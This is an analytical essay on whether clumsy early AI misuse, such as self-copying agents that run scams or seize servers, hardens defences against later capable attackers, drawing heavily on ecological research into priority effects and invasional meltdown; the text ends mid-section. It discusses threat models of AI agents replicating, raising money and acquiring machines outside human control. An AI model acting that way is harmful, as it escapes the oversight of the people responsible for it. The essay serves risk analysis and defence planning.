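# Does early exploitation by weak AI systems harden the world against later misuse?

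## The claim, and how it could be true or false

To harden a system is to make it more difficult to attack. According to one argument, badly flawed artificial intelligence (AI) systems will unintentionally harden the world. The argument is that they will break into computers, run scams and cause accidents before anything both capable and deliberately harmful appears. People will then fix the weaknesses, so easy targets will run out and defences will be in place when a serious attacker arrives. If the argument is right, a few years of clumsy AI misbehaviour would leave the world safer than a few years without it.

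An everyday analogy is a clumsy burglar on a street where nobody locks the back door. He takes a radio and some cash and wakes half the neighbours, and within a month every house has a lock. A professional gang that comes the following year finds nothing open and leaves, so the small theft has protected the residents from a larger one.

The story is plausible, but a few different details would undermine it. Perhaps only half the residents bought locks. The gang might come in through the roof, or the burglar might have sold the gang a list of the houses with jewellery in them. Or the landlord may have been about to replace every door that spring, in which case the burglar made no difference.

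For this argument, hardening means a lasting reduction in what a later attacker can achieve, caused by an earlier incident or the response to it. An early weak system is an AI system that can exploit some openings but is too flawed or limited to cause a catastrophe. The later attacker is more capable and intends serious harm, and may be a person using AI or an AI system itself. A new security measure does not count as hardening if attackers can achieve as much by switching targets, or if it would have been adopted without the incident.

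### Where the argument comes from

People who write about AI risk often put the argument in terms of "free energy", a phrase borrowed from physics, where it means roughly the energy available to do work. They use it to mean the resources and openings that a newcomer could easily seize, such as unpatched computers or poorly guarded money. The less free energy there is, the less a hostile AI system can seize in its first days.

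In 2022, Paul Christiano explained what he meant by AI systems consuming free energy. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and he gave the explanation in the discussion below his essay on where he agreed and disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. AI systems could take the jobs that unaligned systems would otherwise have done, make computers very hard to break into, and improve the equipment of armies and police forces so that a hostile system would gain no great advantage from better technology. He also described a worst case for computers, in which security stays poor but an aligned AI quickly takes over any vulnerable machine before an unaligned one can.

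Another participant was enthusiastic about making civilisation more secure and gave an economic argument for it. An AI system trading on a stock market makes money by spotting wrong prices, so it makes less when fewer prices are wrong. Similarly, it can steal fewer machines when computer security is better.

The AI systems in that exchange were useful and did what their owners wanted. The version of the claim about incompetent, harmful systems appeared in March 2026, in a comment under *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post about AI agents that could spread by copying a few small text files to new servers. (An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions by itself, such as running commands or spending money.) The commenter suggested that it might be good to have "ineffective, bumbling" self-copying agents some time before AI can fully replace humans, because they would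 use up some of the free energy that a later self-copying agent could turn into explosive growth. Another participant agreed that there were upsides, but thought the direct harm was easier to see and expected that people could remove some of that free energy by more benign means.

The 2022 case for consuming free energy supports the 2026 case less than the shared phrase may make it appear, because the 2022 case is about useful systems and the 2026 case is about harmful ones. A computer guarded by an aligned AI is held by someone responsible, who will presumably keep it. But a scam-running agent may lose its computer to a stronger attacker, and the police also have good reason to remove the agent.

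### Some terms from computer security

Much of the evidence on early and late attackers comes from computers, and a few terms recur in it.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Someone can know that a flaw exists without being able to use it, since a reliable exploit may take considerable skill to write, though it takes almost none to copy.

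A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. It protects only the machines where someone installs it, so a flaw that the maker fixed years ago can still be exploitable on many computers. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can often find the vulnerability by comparing the software before and after the change. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has a patch for it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it.

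A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. A botnet is a set of compromised machines under one operator's control. The operator can use them to send spam or flood a website with traffic until it fails, or rent them to someone else.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, like an unlocked door, and an exploit is a method of using that flaw to get in. A patch fixes the flaw, but only on the systems where someone installs it.

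### Four routes to hardening

Early exploitation could harden the world most directly by getting vulnerabilities patched. A defender has to notice the incident, trace it to a vulnerability and tell the maker, who has to write a patch that owners then install. A clumsy attacker makes the incident easier to notice and trace, because it leaves evidence that a careful one would not. It doesn't help with installation, which depends on thousands or millions of owners who may not have heard of the incident. Where the patch is installed, it works against every later attacker who needed that vulnerability, however skilled. But it fixes only that vulnerability, unless the maker also looks for the same mistake elsewhere.

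A second route requires no defender, because the early system consumes or occupies what the later one would have used. No later attacker can steal money that an early scammer has already stolen and wasted, but the stock of easy victims may refill within months as new money arrives, along with people who have never met a scam. A compromised computer remains after the first attacker has moved in, and very often so does the vulnerability. The first attacker's presence may still be enough to keep out an equally capable attacker. Ecologists study a similar phenomenon called priority effects, in which the order that species arrive affects which of them establish. Against a stronger attacker, occupation could make things worse. If one operator has gathered a hundred thousand machines into a botnet, whoever steals the operator's controls gets all of them in an afternoon.

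The third route is improvement in the defenders themselves. After an incident, they may have new detection tools, people who have practised a response, and organisations to coordinate one. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes this as a silver lining, with the early agents serving as a possible rehearsal for larger threats. These gains are broader than a patch, because a team that can spot and contain an intruder can do so whichever vulnerability the intruder used. They are also easier to lose, because staff leave, budgets shrink when nothing happens for a while, and a team's skills can fade without anyone noticing.

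Finally, the public and lawmakers may act after a warning shot, an incident that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe. In principle this route could have the broadest effect, since a law can require every maker to fix a class of flaw or can restrict the systems that cause the trouble. It is also the hardest to predict, because legislators may do nothing or may pass a rule too specific to the last incident to prevent the next one.

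Two commenters under *Personality Self-Replicators* disagreed over how far anyone should want such warnings. One thought it important that good defences be missing at first, so that people would be as alarmed as the arrival of a new kind of intelligent agent warrants. The other objected that the warning has to be real, and would lose its value if people learned that someone could have defended against the agents and chose not to. The first commenter doubted that the public reasons so carefully, but also made a better point. If society defends itself badly through its ordinary failings, and nobody holds back on purpose, that is real evidence of how it would handle something harder.

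Their disagreement shows that the routes can work against each other. Defenders who quickly stop early incidents gain skill, but they also prevent the visible harm that might have led a parliament to act. A run of embarrassing failures may prompt legislation while building less skill. Adding up the benefits of all four routes, as if one incident could deliver each in full, therefore overstates the total benefit.

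### How an early incident can help the later attacker

Four effects work against hardening, and any of them can occur in the same incident as a repair.

An incident can spread tools and knowledge. Once an exploit is in circulation, people who could never have written it can use it, which saves them the time and money needed to develop their own. An early attacker also leaves behind working infrastructure, such as lists of stolen passwords, channels for moving money and computers with backdoors. One comment under *Personality Self-Replicators* made the more general point that every niche filled by self-copying agents changes the environment for others, and may create new niches for agents of the same or another kind. Early agents might then make things easier for later ones, even while using up some of the easily obtained resources.

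Early exploitation can also weaken defenders. Staff who have spent months on small break-ins are tired, and money spent on cleaning up is no longer available for prevention. A serious intrusion is also easier to miss among many trivial alarms. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares its agents with computer viruses, which use up people's money, time and trust, including the resources spent on defence. The same incidents give defenders experience and wear them out, and it is hard to say in advance which effect will dominate. A large company with a standing security team may be stronger after a bad year, while a small hospital may be left in debt.

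Selection is a third danger. The commenter who proposed the benefit of bumbling agents began by warning about it, comparing it to antibiotic resistance. If a course of antibiotics kills most of an infection but stops short, the bacteria that best withstood the drug survive and multiply. The commenter thought that about the worst response to self-copying agents would be to make copying harder until their numbers fall, then stop before they reach zero. The survivors would be the agents that the measure did not catch. The commenter even advised against any measure that was not reasonably certain to remove all the agents in a niche.

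That advice is probably too strong as a general rule. Selection needs a population that copies itself with variations and passes on the useful ones, so it doesn't apply to a single break-in by one faulty system. Another participant answered that the worry would also be smaller, at least for a while, if only a handful of agents existed and they changed little from copy to copy. But where such a population does exist, the commenter's two points conflict. Fighting the agents brings patches and practice but also selects for agents that are harder to fight, while leaving them alone lets them use up the free energy but teaches defenders little.

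The last effect is complacency. Another commenter expected early self-copying agents to make stupid mistakes that no human would make, and jokes about them to spread. People who would rather not believe in the risk could then cite those mistakes as a reason to dismiss it. A successful defence can also make people complacent. If the burglar does not come back, the residents of the street have learned only that their locks are good enough to stop him, but they may conclude that the locks are good in general.

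### Three worries from 2022

The participant in the 2022 exchange who welcomed a more secure civilisation was still "pretty worried" about relying on it, for three reasons. All three are reasons why defences, even if built, might not protect against a particular kind of attacker.

The first worry is that an intelligent adversary looks for the weakest point and attacks there, whereas accidents and crude attacks strike more or less at random. Each added unit of protection therefore takes a great deal of work, because there are so many places to attack.

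Suppose, for illustration, that a network has twenty possible ways in, and each works with probability 0.2, independently of the others. An early weak system that tries one at random succeeds 20 percent of the time. If the defenders close ten and the system still picks from all twenty, its chance drops to 10 percent. A later attacker that can try every way in has a chance of 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent, before the repairs and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, after them. The defenders would have to close eighteen of the twenty to bring that down to 36 percent. They do better if the ways in share a common cause that one repair can remove, or if the attacker risks detection with each attempt. Even so, successful attacks by weak systems can fall sharply while what a strong one can do hardly changes, and statistics on ordinary incidents would not show the difference.

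The second worry is about motives. Great powers might be very interested in harming one another, and their espionage has probably improved the world's security. But none of them wants to release a plague that kills everybody, so their rivalry gives them no reason to build defences against one, and their spying may not have improved the world's protection against disease. AI might also reveal attacks that no rival had thought of.

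Much the same applies to early AI incidents. An AI agent that runs scams gives banks a reason to improve their checks on payments, but it gives nobody a reason to monitor orders for dangerous biological material. If early systems mostly steal and pester, the defences people build in response will be against theft and pestering, while the later attacker by definition intends something worse. Some skills carry over, such as tracing an intruder through a network, but defences built for a specific target probably carry over much less.

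The third worry is that making an economy more efficient can make it less resilient. Much of an economy's sophistication comes from firms pursuing better returns in peacetime, which they do by centralising and trimming supply chains. A sophisticated economy may therefore withstand disruption less well than a simpler one. This counts against the stock-market example. An economy in which clever traders have already taken every easy profit leaves less for an unaligned AI to earn, but it may also depend on a few suppliers that such an AI could knock out. Security has a similar problem. If every company responds to a wave of incidents by buying protection from the same excellent firm, most of them will be safer on most days, but an attacker who gets inside that firm will be inside all of them.

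### Five questions to ask of any incident

Whether an early incident hardened anything is a factual question that must be answered case by case. Five questions cover most of the ways the argument can fail.

The incident has to come early enough for the response to be finished before the later attacker arrives. Two years might allow time for new laws as well as patches, but two weeks allows time for little more than patching the best-run machines. With AI the gap may be short because the early agent can itself become the later attacker. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that can switch to any model from any provider, so an incompetent agent that holds some servers and a little money could become competent on the day a better model comes out. An incident can also come too early, if the machines and people it affected are no longer in place when the later attacker arrives.

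New break-ins through a vulnerability may stop because owners have patched it or because an earlier intruder is keeping others out, and the two cases may look alike from outside. In the second case, the protection lasts only until someone removes the intruder, which a later attacker may be able to do more easily than the owner. Patched and unpatched machines usually exist side by side, so a useful answer states what proportion of machines had been patched by a given date.

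A patch helps most when later attackers have few alternatives to the vulnerability it fixes. A capable attacker may find vulnerabilities that the early one never touched, or may need none. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists honest ways for an agent to raise money, including gig work and donations, along with dishonest ones, and notes that agents can afford to work for far less than a human. Stopping all online scams would not cut off that honest income.

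An effect that looks like hardening may not last. The same post describes Emotet, a family of malicious software. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries jointly seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. A month after the raids, the operation would have looked like hardening, but it had only reduced one group's capacity for a time. The openings that Emotet used were presumably still there when it returned.

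The hardest of the five questions is whether the defence would have come anyway, because answering it means estimating what would have happened without the incident. Software makers look for flaws in their own products, researchers report others, and governments sometimes legislate before a disaster. If an incident only brings a repair forward by a month, its benefit is one month of earlier protection. *Personality Self-Replicators* urges hosting companies, AI providers and financial services to plan for self-copying agents before any have spread. If they do, later attackers will face much the same defences even if weak agents never cause an incident. If they wait for an incident, more of the resulting protection can be attributed to it, but the damage it caused has to be subtracted from that benefit.

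## When early species keep later ones out

Ecologists have recognised priority effects, the effects of the order in which species arrive, for about a century (Stroud, Delory and colleagues, 2024, *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*). If two grasses are sown a year apart in a bare plot, the first may cover it permanently.

Most of the research concerns early species that hinder later ones. This is the closest biological parallel to the idea that weak AI systems could use up what a later attacker needs. Ecologists can test the effect by preparing many copies of the same community and adding the early species to only some of them, which nobody can do with the internet. Early species can also help later ones, and when invaders make it easier for other invaders to follow, ecologists call it invasional meltdown.

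### Using up the resource or changing the conditions

A species' niche is the set of conditions and resources it needs to survive. In niche preemption, the early species uses up something the later one needs, such as a nutrient, light or bare rock to settle on. In niche modification, the early species changes the conditions the later one encounters.

An experiment in *Biotic resistance predictably shifts microbial invasion regimes* is a clear case of modification. The resident bacterium, *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*, made its surroundings more acidic, which slowed the growth of an invading bacterium, *Sporosarcina ureae*. The experimenters then added a buffer, a chemical that resists changes in acidity. The more buffer they added, the less the resident held the invader back, even though the resident was still present.

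The two mechanisms fail under different conditions. Extra food would rescue a starving newcomer but might do little for one poisoned by acid. Stroud and colleagues list as an open question when priority effects work by preemption and when they work by modification, so an ecologist who sees an early species keeping others out often can't say what would let them in.

Arrival order often makes no difference. In his 2015 review *Historical contingency in community assembly*, Stanford ecologist Tadashi Fukami set out two requirements for it to matter. Some of the species that could reach the site must be able to produce priority effects on one another, and the first of these to arrive must grow quickly enough to use up or alter the niche before the next one comes.

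A priority effect between two species depends largely on how much their needs overlap. If they live on different things, each may grow as though the other were absent. If they share a resource, a priority effect still requires the early species to use a lot of it and the later one to suffer from the shortage. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that ran only romance scams would use up little of what an attacker on a power grid needs.

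Whether an early species keeps a later one out depends partly on how fast it grows relative to the gap between their arrivals. Bacteria that divide every hour can fill a flask in a day or two, so a two-day head start may decide the outcome. The same head start would make almost no difference for oak trees because they grow so slowly.

### A worked example of preemption

Suppose one nutrient limits growth in a pond, and there are 10 units of it when nothing is eating it. When R units are present, each species grows at a daily rate of 0.1R − m, where m is its death rate. Its population holds steady when 0.1R equals m and declines when R is any lower. Ecologists call the value of R at which the population holds steady R*, following David Tilman's consumer-resource model.

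| Species | Death rate m | R* | Daily growth at 10 units | Daily growth at 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival | 0.4 | 4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Less efficient newcomer | 0.6 | 6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| More efficient newcomer | 0.2 | 2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The first species to arrive finds 10 units of nutrient and multiplies. Its growing population eats the nutrient down to 4 units, where births only just replace deaths. The less efficient newcomer needs 6 units, so it could have lived in the empty pond, but now only 4 remain. Its population halves about every three and a half days until it is gone.

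The more efficient newcomer needs only 2 units, so it still grows at 4 units and pulls the nutrient down further. Once the level drops below 4, the first arrival starts to decline. The level eventually settles at 2 units, and only the newcomer survives.

The first species did slow the more efficient newcomer. That newcomer would multiply a millionfold in about 17 days in an empty pond, but it needs about 69 days when the first species holds the nutrient at 4 units. The extra seven weeks might be very valuable to a defender who could use them, but a delay isn't enough for hardening, which requires a lasting fall in an attacker's prospects. The first species also has to survive, because if it dies out, the nutrient climbs back to 10 units and even the less efficient species can move in.

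The first arrival used up the 6 units of free energy that were easiest to live on and left the other 4. An early AI scammer might likewise use up the supply of people whom a crude message can fool, but a later one with better messages could still profit from everyone else.

### When arrival order decides the winner

In the pond, the order of arrival changes only the timing. If the less efficient species had come first, it would have left 6 units of the resource. The first arrival in the table needs only 4, so it would still have displaced the less efficient species. With a single resource and fixed growth rates, the species with the lowest R* eventually wins, whichever came first.

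Arrival order can decide the final outcome only if something else favours whichever species is already common. Zou and Rudolf (2023), in *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, trace the standard theory of priority effects to the competition models of Lotka and Volterra. In those models, order matters when each of two species limits the other more than itself. The species that arrives first has time to become numerous, and its numbers then keep the other from growing.

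An example shows how far this protection reaches. Suppose the site can support 1,000 of the resident species, its carrying capacity there, and each individual of either species crowds the other species as much as 1.5 of that species' own members would. A newcomer then faces as much crowding as 1,500 of its own kind would cause, so it can grow only if its own carrying capacity is above 1,500. If the newcomer had filled the site first, the original resident could enter only if the newcomer's capacity were below about 667.

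Arrival order decides the outcome only when the newcomer's capacity is between 667 and 1,500. A weaker newcomer would lose even with a head start, and a stronger one wins even if it arrives late. The exact limits depend on the numbers chosen, but in this model an early occupant does not keep out a much stronger newcomer, such as the later attacker in the hardening argument.

Real species do not always behave as these models assume. Zou and Rudolf point out that early arrivals can also gain an advantage by changing as individuals, without increasing in number. Dragonfly larvae that arrive early in a pond grow larger and can then eat the smaller ones that arrive later. Some reef fish become more aggressive towards late arrivals. An early AI agent could perhaps gain a similar advantage by learning to defend the machines it held, but it would then no longer be very weak.

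Evidence on how long such advantages last comes largely from bacteria and other small organisms. Zou and Rudolf gathered 268 studies and could compare the length of 257 of them with the organisms' lifespans. In 109, the experiment lasted one generation or less, mostly with slow-growing organisms such as plants, fish and amphibians. Another 121 lasted more than five generations, mostly with microbes and other fast breeders, and only 27 fell in between. Experiments on plants and larger animals can therefore show in detail how an early species gains an advantage, but they usually stop before anyone knows whether it persists.

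### A failed invasion that shifted the residents

The hardening argument concerns early intruders that do limited damage and then fail or get removed. Most research on invasions is about species that succeeded, but *The impact of failure* (Mallon, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) examines the effects an unsuccessful invader leaves behind.

The researchers prepared soil communities that ranged from low to high bacterial diversity and introduced *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that often gets into soil but usually dies out there. They then measured which bacteria were present, and which resources and how wide a range of them the community used. They expected the failed invasion to reduce both the diversity of the residents and the range of resources they used, especially in communities that started with little diversity.

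Both increased. The residents also came to rely less on the resources that *E. coli* used, and this change was largest in the least diverse communities. According to Indiana Public Media's (2023) account of the research, competition forced some microbes to switch resources, while microbes that did not compete with the invader became more abundant.

The direction of this shift counts against the hardening argument. Because the residents moved away from the resources the invader uses, a second *E. coli* may meet less competition than the first did. The drop in competition would be largest in the least diverse communities. An invader that needs different resources might meet more competition, since the residents now use a wider range and may have started using the ones it needs.

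Mallon and colleagues thought the *E. coli* invasion would probably affect later ones, but they inferred this from the change in the residents, so the effect on a second invader remains a prediction. That effect depends on whether the residents return to their old resources once *E. coli* has gone. If they return within weeks, only an invader that arrived soon after *E. coli* would benefit.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a failed invader changes the resident community. In *Lose-lose consequences of bacterial community-driven invasions in soil*, Liu and Salles (2024) mixed communities of bacteria into soil that already had its own and tracked the results for up to 60 days. Even when the incoming community was only about 5 percent as dense as the resident one and 99 percent of the invaders died, the resident community developed differently and changed how it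 processed carbohydrates.

By contrast, *Divergent Temporal Response of Abundant and Rare Bacterial Communities* reports no significant overall change in the bacterial community of marsh sediment after a brief invasion by a disease-causing strain of *E. coli*. The researchers suggested that their result may have differed from earlier work on simpler communities because the sediment was naturally more diverse. That would fit Mallon and colleagues' finding that diverse communities shifted less. The marsh researchers sampled only before the invasion and five days after it, so they could have missed a short-lived change.

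The most likely reading is that failed invaders can change a community, that simple communities change more easily, and that these changes don't necessarily make the next invasion harder.

### What predicted resistance in 680 communities

If resistance comes from using up resources, communities that have used more should resist better. In *Relationships between community composition, productivity and invasion resistance in semi-natural bacterial microcosms* (2021), Jones, Rivett and colleagues tested this on 680 bacterial communities from rainwater pools among the roots of beech trees in southern England.

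They filtered the samples, removed the fungi and grew each community in a "tea" made from beech leaves, so that all faced the same conditions. After 14 days they added one of two bacteria, *Pseudomonas fluorescens* or *Pseudomonas putida*, at roughly the same density as the residents. Both invaders carried a gene that made them glow, which let the researchers estimate how many were still alive after one, four and seven days. They ran the procedure four times and averaged the results.

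The best predictor of resistance was the residents' productivity, measured by cell counts and respiration. The more the residents had grown before the invasion, the fewer invaders survived. Productivity a week before the invasion predicted the invaders' survival even better than productivity on the day, which suggests that resistance depends partly on how quickly a community uses up its resources. Communities that started with many bacteria from one group, which includes relatives of *E. coli*, tended to be productive and hard to invade.

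Diversity accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in the survival of *P. fluorescens* and 6 percent for *P. putida*. In an earlier experiment with communities of two to five strains, it accounted for 70 percent. Jones and colleagues suggest that the benefit of diversity levels off, and that their communities, with 66 to 236 kinds of bacteria each, were already past that point.

They also estimated how much of the effect of a community's starting composition on the invaders came through productivity. In standardised units, the total effect was −0.43, of which −0.30 came through productivity. These figures are rough because the statistical model fitted the data rather poorly. Measures of more specialised abilities, such as breaking down cellulose or chitin, added little.

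This is good support for preemption, but Jones and colleagues measured productivity without controlling it, so something else about the productive communities may have hurt the invaders. For instance, a community that has been short of food for a while may start making antibiotics. Many invader populations also fell too low to detect, especially by the later dates. The full set of measurements explained between 8 and 59 percent of the variation in survival, depending on the invader and the day.

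A soil experiment in *Bridging ecological assembly process and community stability upon bacterial invasions* points the same way. After 20 days, *E. coli* had survived better in soil with few bacteria than in soil where researchers had established dense communities, and the usual link between diversity and resistance did not appear. For AI, this suggests counting the vulnerabilities that remain, since many different early incidents could still leave most vulnerabilities untouched.

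Resistance also depends on which species is invading. *Environmentally mediated interactions predict community assembly and invasion success* describes simulated invasions of stable communities of gut bacteria, based on the study's own laboratory measurements of growth rates and interactions. In the simulations, *E. coli* could invade 24.1 percent of the communities that lacked it, while *Bacteroides ovatus* could invade 97.6 percent. In tests on 13 living communities, the model predicted every invasion that took place.

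Other species hold *E. coli* back but hardly affect *B. ovatus*, even though *E. coli* looks like the stronger invader on its own, where it grows faster and reaches higher numbers. The same communities were therefore well protected against *E. coli* and almost open to *B. ovatus*. Testing them only with *E. coli* would have made them seem fairly secure.

### Keeping invaders out or keeping them rare

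Ecologists use the term "biotic resistance" for the ability of resident species to reduce an invader's success. An invader has to arrive, establish itself, grow and spread before it has much impact, and residents may interfere at any of these stages. With a serious attacker, it matters a great deal whether resistance prevents the harm by keeping the invader out altogether or only limits its numbers, because a small surviving population can spread later if conditions improve.

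The best-known test outside the laboratory is *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (Levine, Adler and Yelenik, 2004), which pooled the results of many experiments on how competing plants, plant diversity, herbivores and soil fungi affected invading plants. All except the fungi had large negative effects, and herbivores reduced invasion about as much as competitors did. Levine and colleagues found little evidence that resident species repelled invasions completely. Residents made each individual invader less likely to establish, and they kept invaders' numbers down where some did establish.

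In laboratory experiments for *Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition*, researchers picked strains of *E. coli* that could invade and suppress a resident strain of the same species when it was alone. None of them established when the researchers added a community of 15 other gut species.

These results qualify the pond result, where a more efficient newcomer always got in. Each of those *E. coli* strains was a better competitor than the single resident, but it also needed nutrients that none of the 15 other species had taken. An invader that can beat any one resident may still lose to all of them together. Going from one species to 16 made a great difference here, whereas going from 66 kinds to 236 in the tree-hole experiment made hardly any.

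Complete exclusion is less common in more complex material. *Microbial community composition interacts with local abiotic conditions to drive colonization resistance* describes an experiment in which researchers added a strain of *E. coli* to live and sterilised stool samples from three people. Over 72 hours, the live communities clearly reduced the strain's numbers, but they pushed it below the level of detection in only two of the containers.

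More recent field research has complicated the 2004 result without overturning it. In *Stage dependence of Elton's biotic resistance hypothesis of biological invasions*, Guo, Pyšek and colleagues studied 12,056 plant communities in the Czech Republic to test the ecologist Charles Elton's idea that communities with more species resist invasion better. They found that whether this held depended on the stage of the invasion. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*, likewise treats resistance as changing over time and depending on the mechanism and on how researchers measure the invader's performance.

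Invaders that get through can do considerable damage. Thakur, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems*, pooled 775 studies and found that one of the most consistent effects was a loss of native plant diversity where invasive plants had spread. Studies of impact mostly concern invaders that succeeded, so they can't show how often resident species keep invaders out, but they do show that established communities sometimes fail to.

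Part of the reason may be that resident communities outdoors rarely stay undisturbed. In *Disturbances can facilitate prior invasions more than subsequent invasions in microbial communities*, Lear, Hesse and Buckling introduced an invader to a community of five bacterial species at eight different times, four before a disturbance and four after. The invader did best when it arrived immediately after the disturbance, and later introductions had almost no success. A disturbance seems to free resources for a short time, until something takes them.

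Removing an incumbent can have the same effect over a much longer timescale. Stroud and colleagues describe how birds and placental mammals diversified rapidly after a mass extinction killed off the other dinosaurs, spreading into niches those dinosaurs had occupied. Likewise, whoever removes a clumsy AI agent from a set of computers has to patch them before the next intruder arrives.

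## When early invaders let later ones in

In 1999, the ecologists Simberloff and Von Holle introduced the idea of invasional meltdown, a process in which non-native species "facilitate one another's invasion in various ways", so that more of them survive or do more damage. Invasions speed up in a meltdown, whereas they should slow down if resident species resist newcomers, because each arrival would leave less room for the next.

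The definition combines a weak claim, that one invader sometimes makes things easier for another, with a strong claim, that this happens so often that invaders and their effects pile up faster and faster. Simberloff (2015) complained in *Two's company* that many writers use the term as a loose metaphor. The weak claim matters more for hardening, because a single serious attacker who benefits from earlier incidents could do great harm even if break-ins in general never accelerate.

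### Ants, crabs and snails on Christmas Island

The best-documented case comes from Christmas Island, a mostly rainforested Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. The red land crab is the main consumer on the forest floor, where it eats seedlings, fallen leaves and snails. Intact forest has more than one crab burrow per square metre.

The yellow crazy ant reached the island in the early twentieth century and stayed rare for decades, with no obvious effect. Its numbers rose only after it began feeding on honeydew, a sugary liquid that sap-sucking scale insects excrete. People had brought some of these insects to the island more recently. The ants and the scale insects multiplied together, and the ants formed supercolonies with many queens and thousands of workers per square metre. Observers first found a supercolony in 1989. By 2001 supercolonies covered about 25 square kilometres, a quarter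 of the island's rainforest.

The ants swarm over a crab and spray formic acid on its eyes and mouthparts. The crab usually dies within 48 hours, and the ants then nest in its burrow. In *Invasional "meltdown" on an oceanic island*, O'Dowd, Green and Lake (2003) estimate that 10 to 15 million crabs have died, or a quarter to a third of the population. They also compared six one-hectare sites inside supercolonies with six similar, uninvaded sites nearby.

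| Average per site | With supercolony | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Crab burrows in 80 m² | 2.3 | 95.7 |
| Dead crabs in 80 m² | 51.8 | 0 |
| Seedlings in 80 m² | 1,375.8 | 44.7 |
| Ground under leaf litter | 87% | 43% |

The ants didn't invade sites at random, so the comparison can't rule out other differences between invaded and uninvaded sites. It is still fairly convincing, because the ants had arrived only one or two years earlier, the mix of large trees was much the same with and without them, and removing crabs from small plots in earlier experiments had also changed how many seedlings grew and how fast litter broke down. O'Dowd and colleagues predicted that other invaders would soon follow the ants.

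In *Invasional meltdown* (2011), Green, O'Dowd and colleagues modelled the spread of the giant African land snail across 750 sites over seven years and found that ant supercolonies raised the probability of invasion 253-fold. If that figure is a simple ratio of probabilities, the chance of invasion without a supercolony was below 0.4 percent. Snails survived 115 times longer in supercolonies than in intact forest and were 20 times as abundant. They were also more likely to reach a site if neighbouring sites already had them, so each invaded site helped to supply snails to others.

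The strongest evidence came from places where people suppressed the ant supercolonies. Crabs moved back in, and snails became far less likely to invade than where the ants remained. But new supercolonies kept forming elsewhere on the island, so people had to keep suppressing them.

### The loss of a defender

The ants helped the snails only indirectly, by killing the crabs that ate them and leaving the snails alone. While the crabs were there, the scarcity of snails in the forest was poor evidence of how well snails could do without crabs.

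Other invaders have similarly reduced native animals that held another invader back. *Revisiting invasional meltdown* (Ricciardi and Simberloff, 2025) describes ponds in western North America where introduced bluegill fish reduced the number of predatory dragonfly nymphs, so more tadpoles of introduced American bullfrogs survived. In Australia, monitor lizards died from eating poisonous cane toads, and feral cats became more common. In California, the European green crab cut the numbers of native clams tenfold. The introduced eastern gem clam had been scarce there for decades and became abundant after these competitors declined.

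An early AI agent that wore out a security team could do similar damage without controlling many computers. The number of unpatched machines would stay the same, but a later attacker would find their vulnerabilities easier to exploit because fewer people would be guarding them.

The damage can also extend beyond the places the early invader reaches. Red crabs migrate every year to breed, and many from ant-free forest died when their route crossed an ant supercolony, so forest that the ants never entered could also lose its crabs. Likewise, if twenty hospitals share one team of security specialists, a long clean-up at one leaves the other nineteen with less protection.

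Losing a defender helps only the invaders it was holding back. Several much smaller introduced snails live in intact forest on Christmas Island, perhaps because crabs can't easily find or handle them. There is also some doubt about how much of the giant snail's gain came from the loss of its predator. Green and colleagues emphasise the safety from crabs, while Ricciardi and Simberloff add that the uneaten leaf litter gave the snail more food. The recovery doesn't show how much each contributed, because returning crabs eat both the snails and the litter.

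### How strong the evidence is

Help between pairs of invaders seems to be common. *Structuring evidence for invasional meltdown* (Braga, Gómez-Aparicio and colleagues, 2018) found 150 studies of the hypothesis, most of which supported it. But few of the supporting studies covered whole communities or ecosystems, where the strong claim has to hold. The evidence was also mostly against the idea that two invaders each improve the other's survival, growth or numbers.

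One introduced species can help another without making it more common. If an introduced bee pollinates an introduced plant that already gets enough pollination, the plant's population doesn't grow as a result. Help increases a population only if it supplies something whose shortage was limiting the species. Similarly, a leaked list of passwords adds little to what attackers can achieve if they could already get in without it.

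A dispute over the North American Great Lakes shows how hard the strong claim is to prove. In 2011, DeVanna and colleagues argued that the lakes had not had a meltdown. They pointed out that zebra and quagga mussels accounted for most of the reported help, that the mussels helped native species about as often as foreign ones, and that the species they helped had not gone on to help others.

Ricciardi and Simberloff reply that one dominant helper is enough, and that help to native species is an objection only if those species then resist invaders. They also describe a chain of effects in which the invasive sea lamprey contributed to a collapse of lake trout, which allowed a small foreign fish, the alewife, to multiply, and the alewife then fed introduced Chinook salmon. But they accept that changes in transport largely explain the rate at which new species reached the lakes. Similarly, a rise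 in AI break-ins after some early incidents might only mean that more agents were in use.

Ricciardi and Simberloff expect meltdowns to stop and start. In Hawaii, an African grass made fires larger and more frequent. The supply of nitrogen in the soil rose, which helped keep the grass dominant. On the island of Hawaii, the nitrogen supply later fell back and the grass declined, but an invasive tree, *Morella faya*, took over instead of the original vegetation. During the years of grass, the land might have looked like a settled community, so a quiet period after an early invasion is weak evidence that the next invader will fail.

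### What a first plant leaves in the soil

A plant can affect later ones after it has gone, by using up nutrients or changing the microbes in the soil. In *Invasional meltdown mediated by plant–soil feedbacks may depend on community diversity* (2022), Chen and van Kleunen tested whether a foreign plant grows better in soil left by another foreign plant than in soil left by a native one.

The researchers grew five alien and five native species as "invaders" in pots in a German glasshouse, some alone and some among one, two or four other native species. Other pots held only those native communities or no plants. After ten weeks they removed the plants, put the soil into new pots and planted one seedling in each. Nine weeks later they weighed 1,852 of these second plants.

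Almost all the second plants did worse in used soil, and they produced about 26 percent less biomass there than in soil where nothing had grown. In soil that had held only an invader, they produced about 14 percent less biomass after their own species than after a different one. Alien seedlings, however, grew 10.5 percent larger after a different alien species than after a native invader. That result was only marginally significant, but in the larger set of pots that included native communities, the difference was 7.2 percent and clearly significant. Native seedlings showed no such difference.

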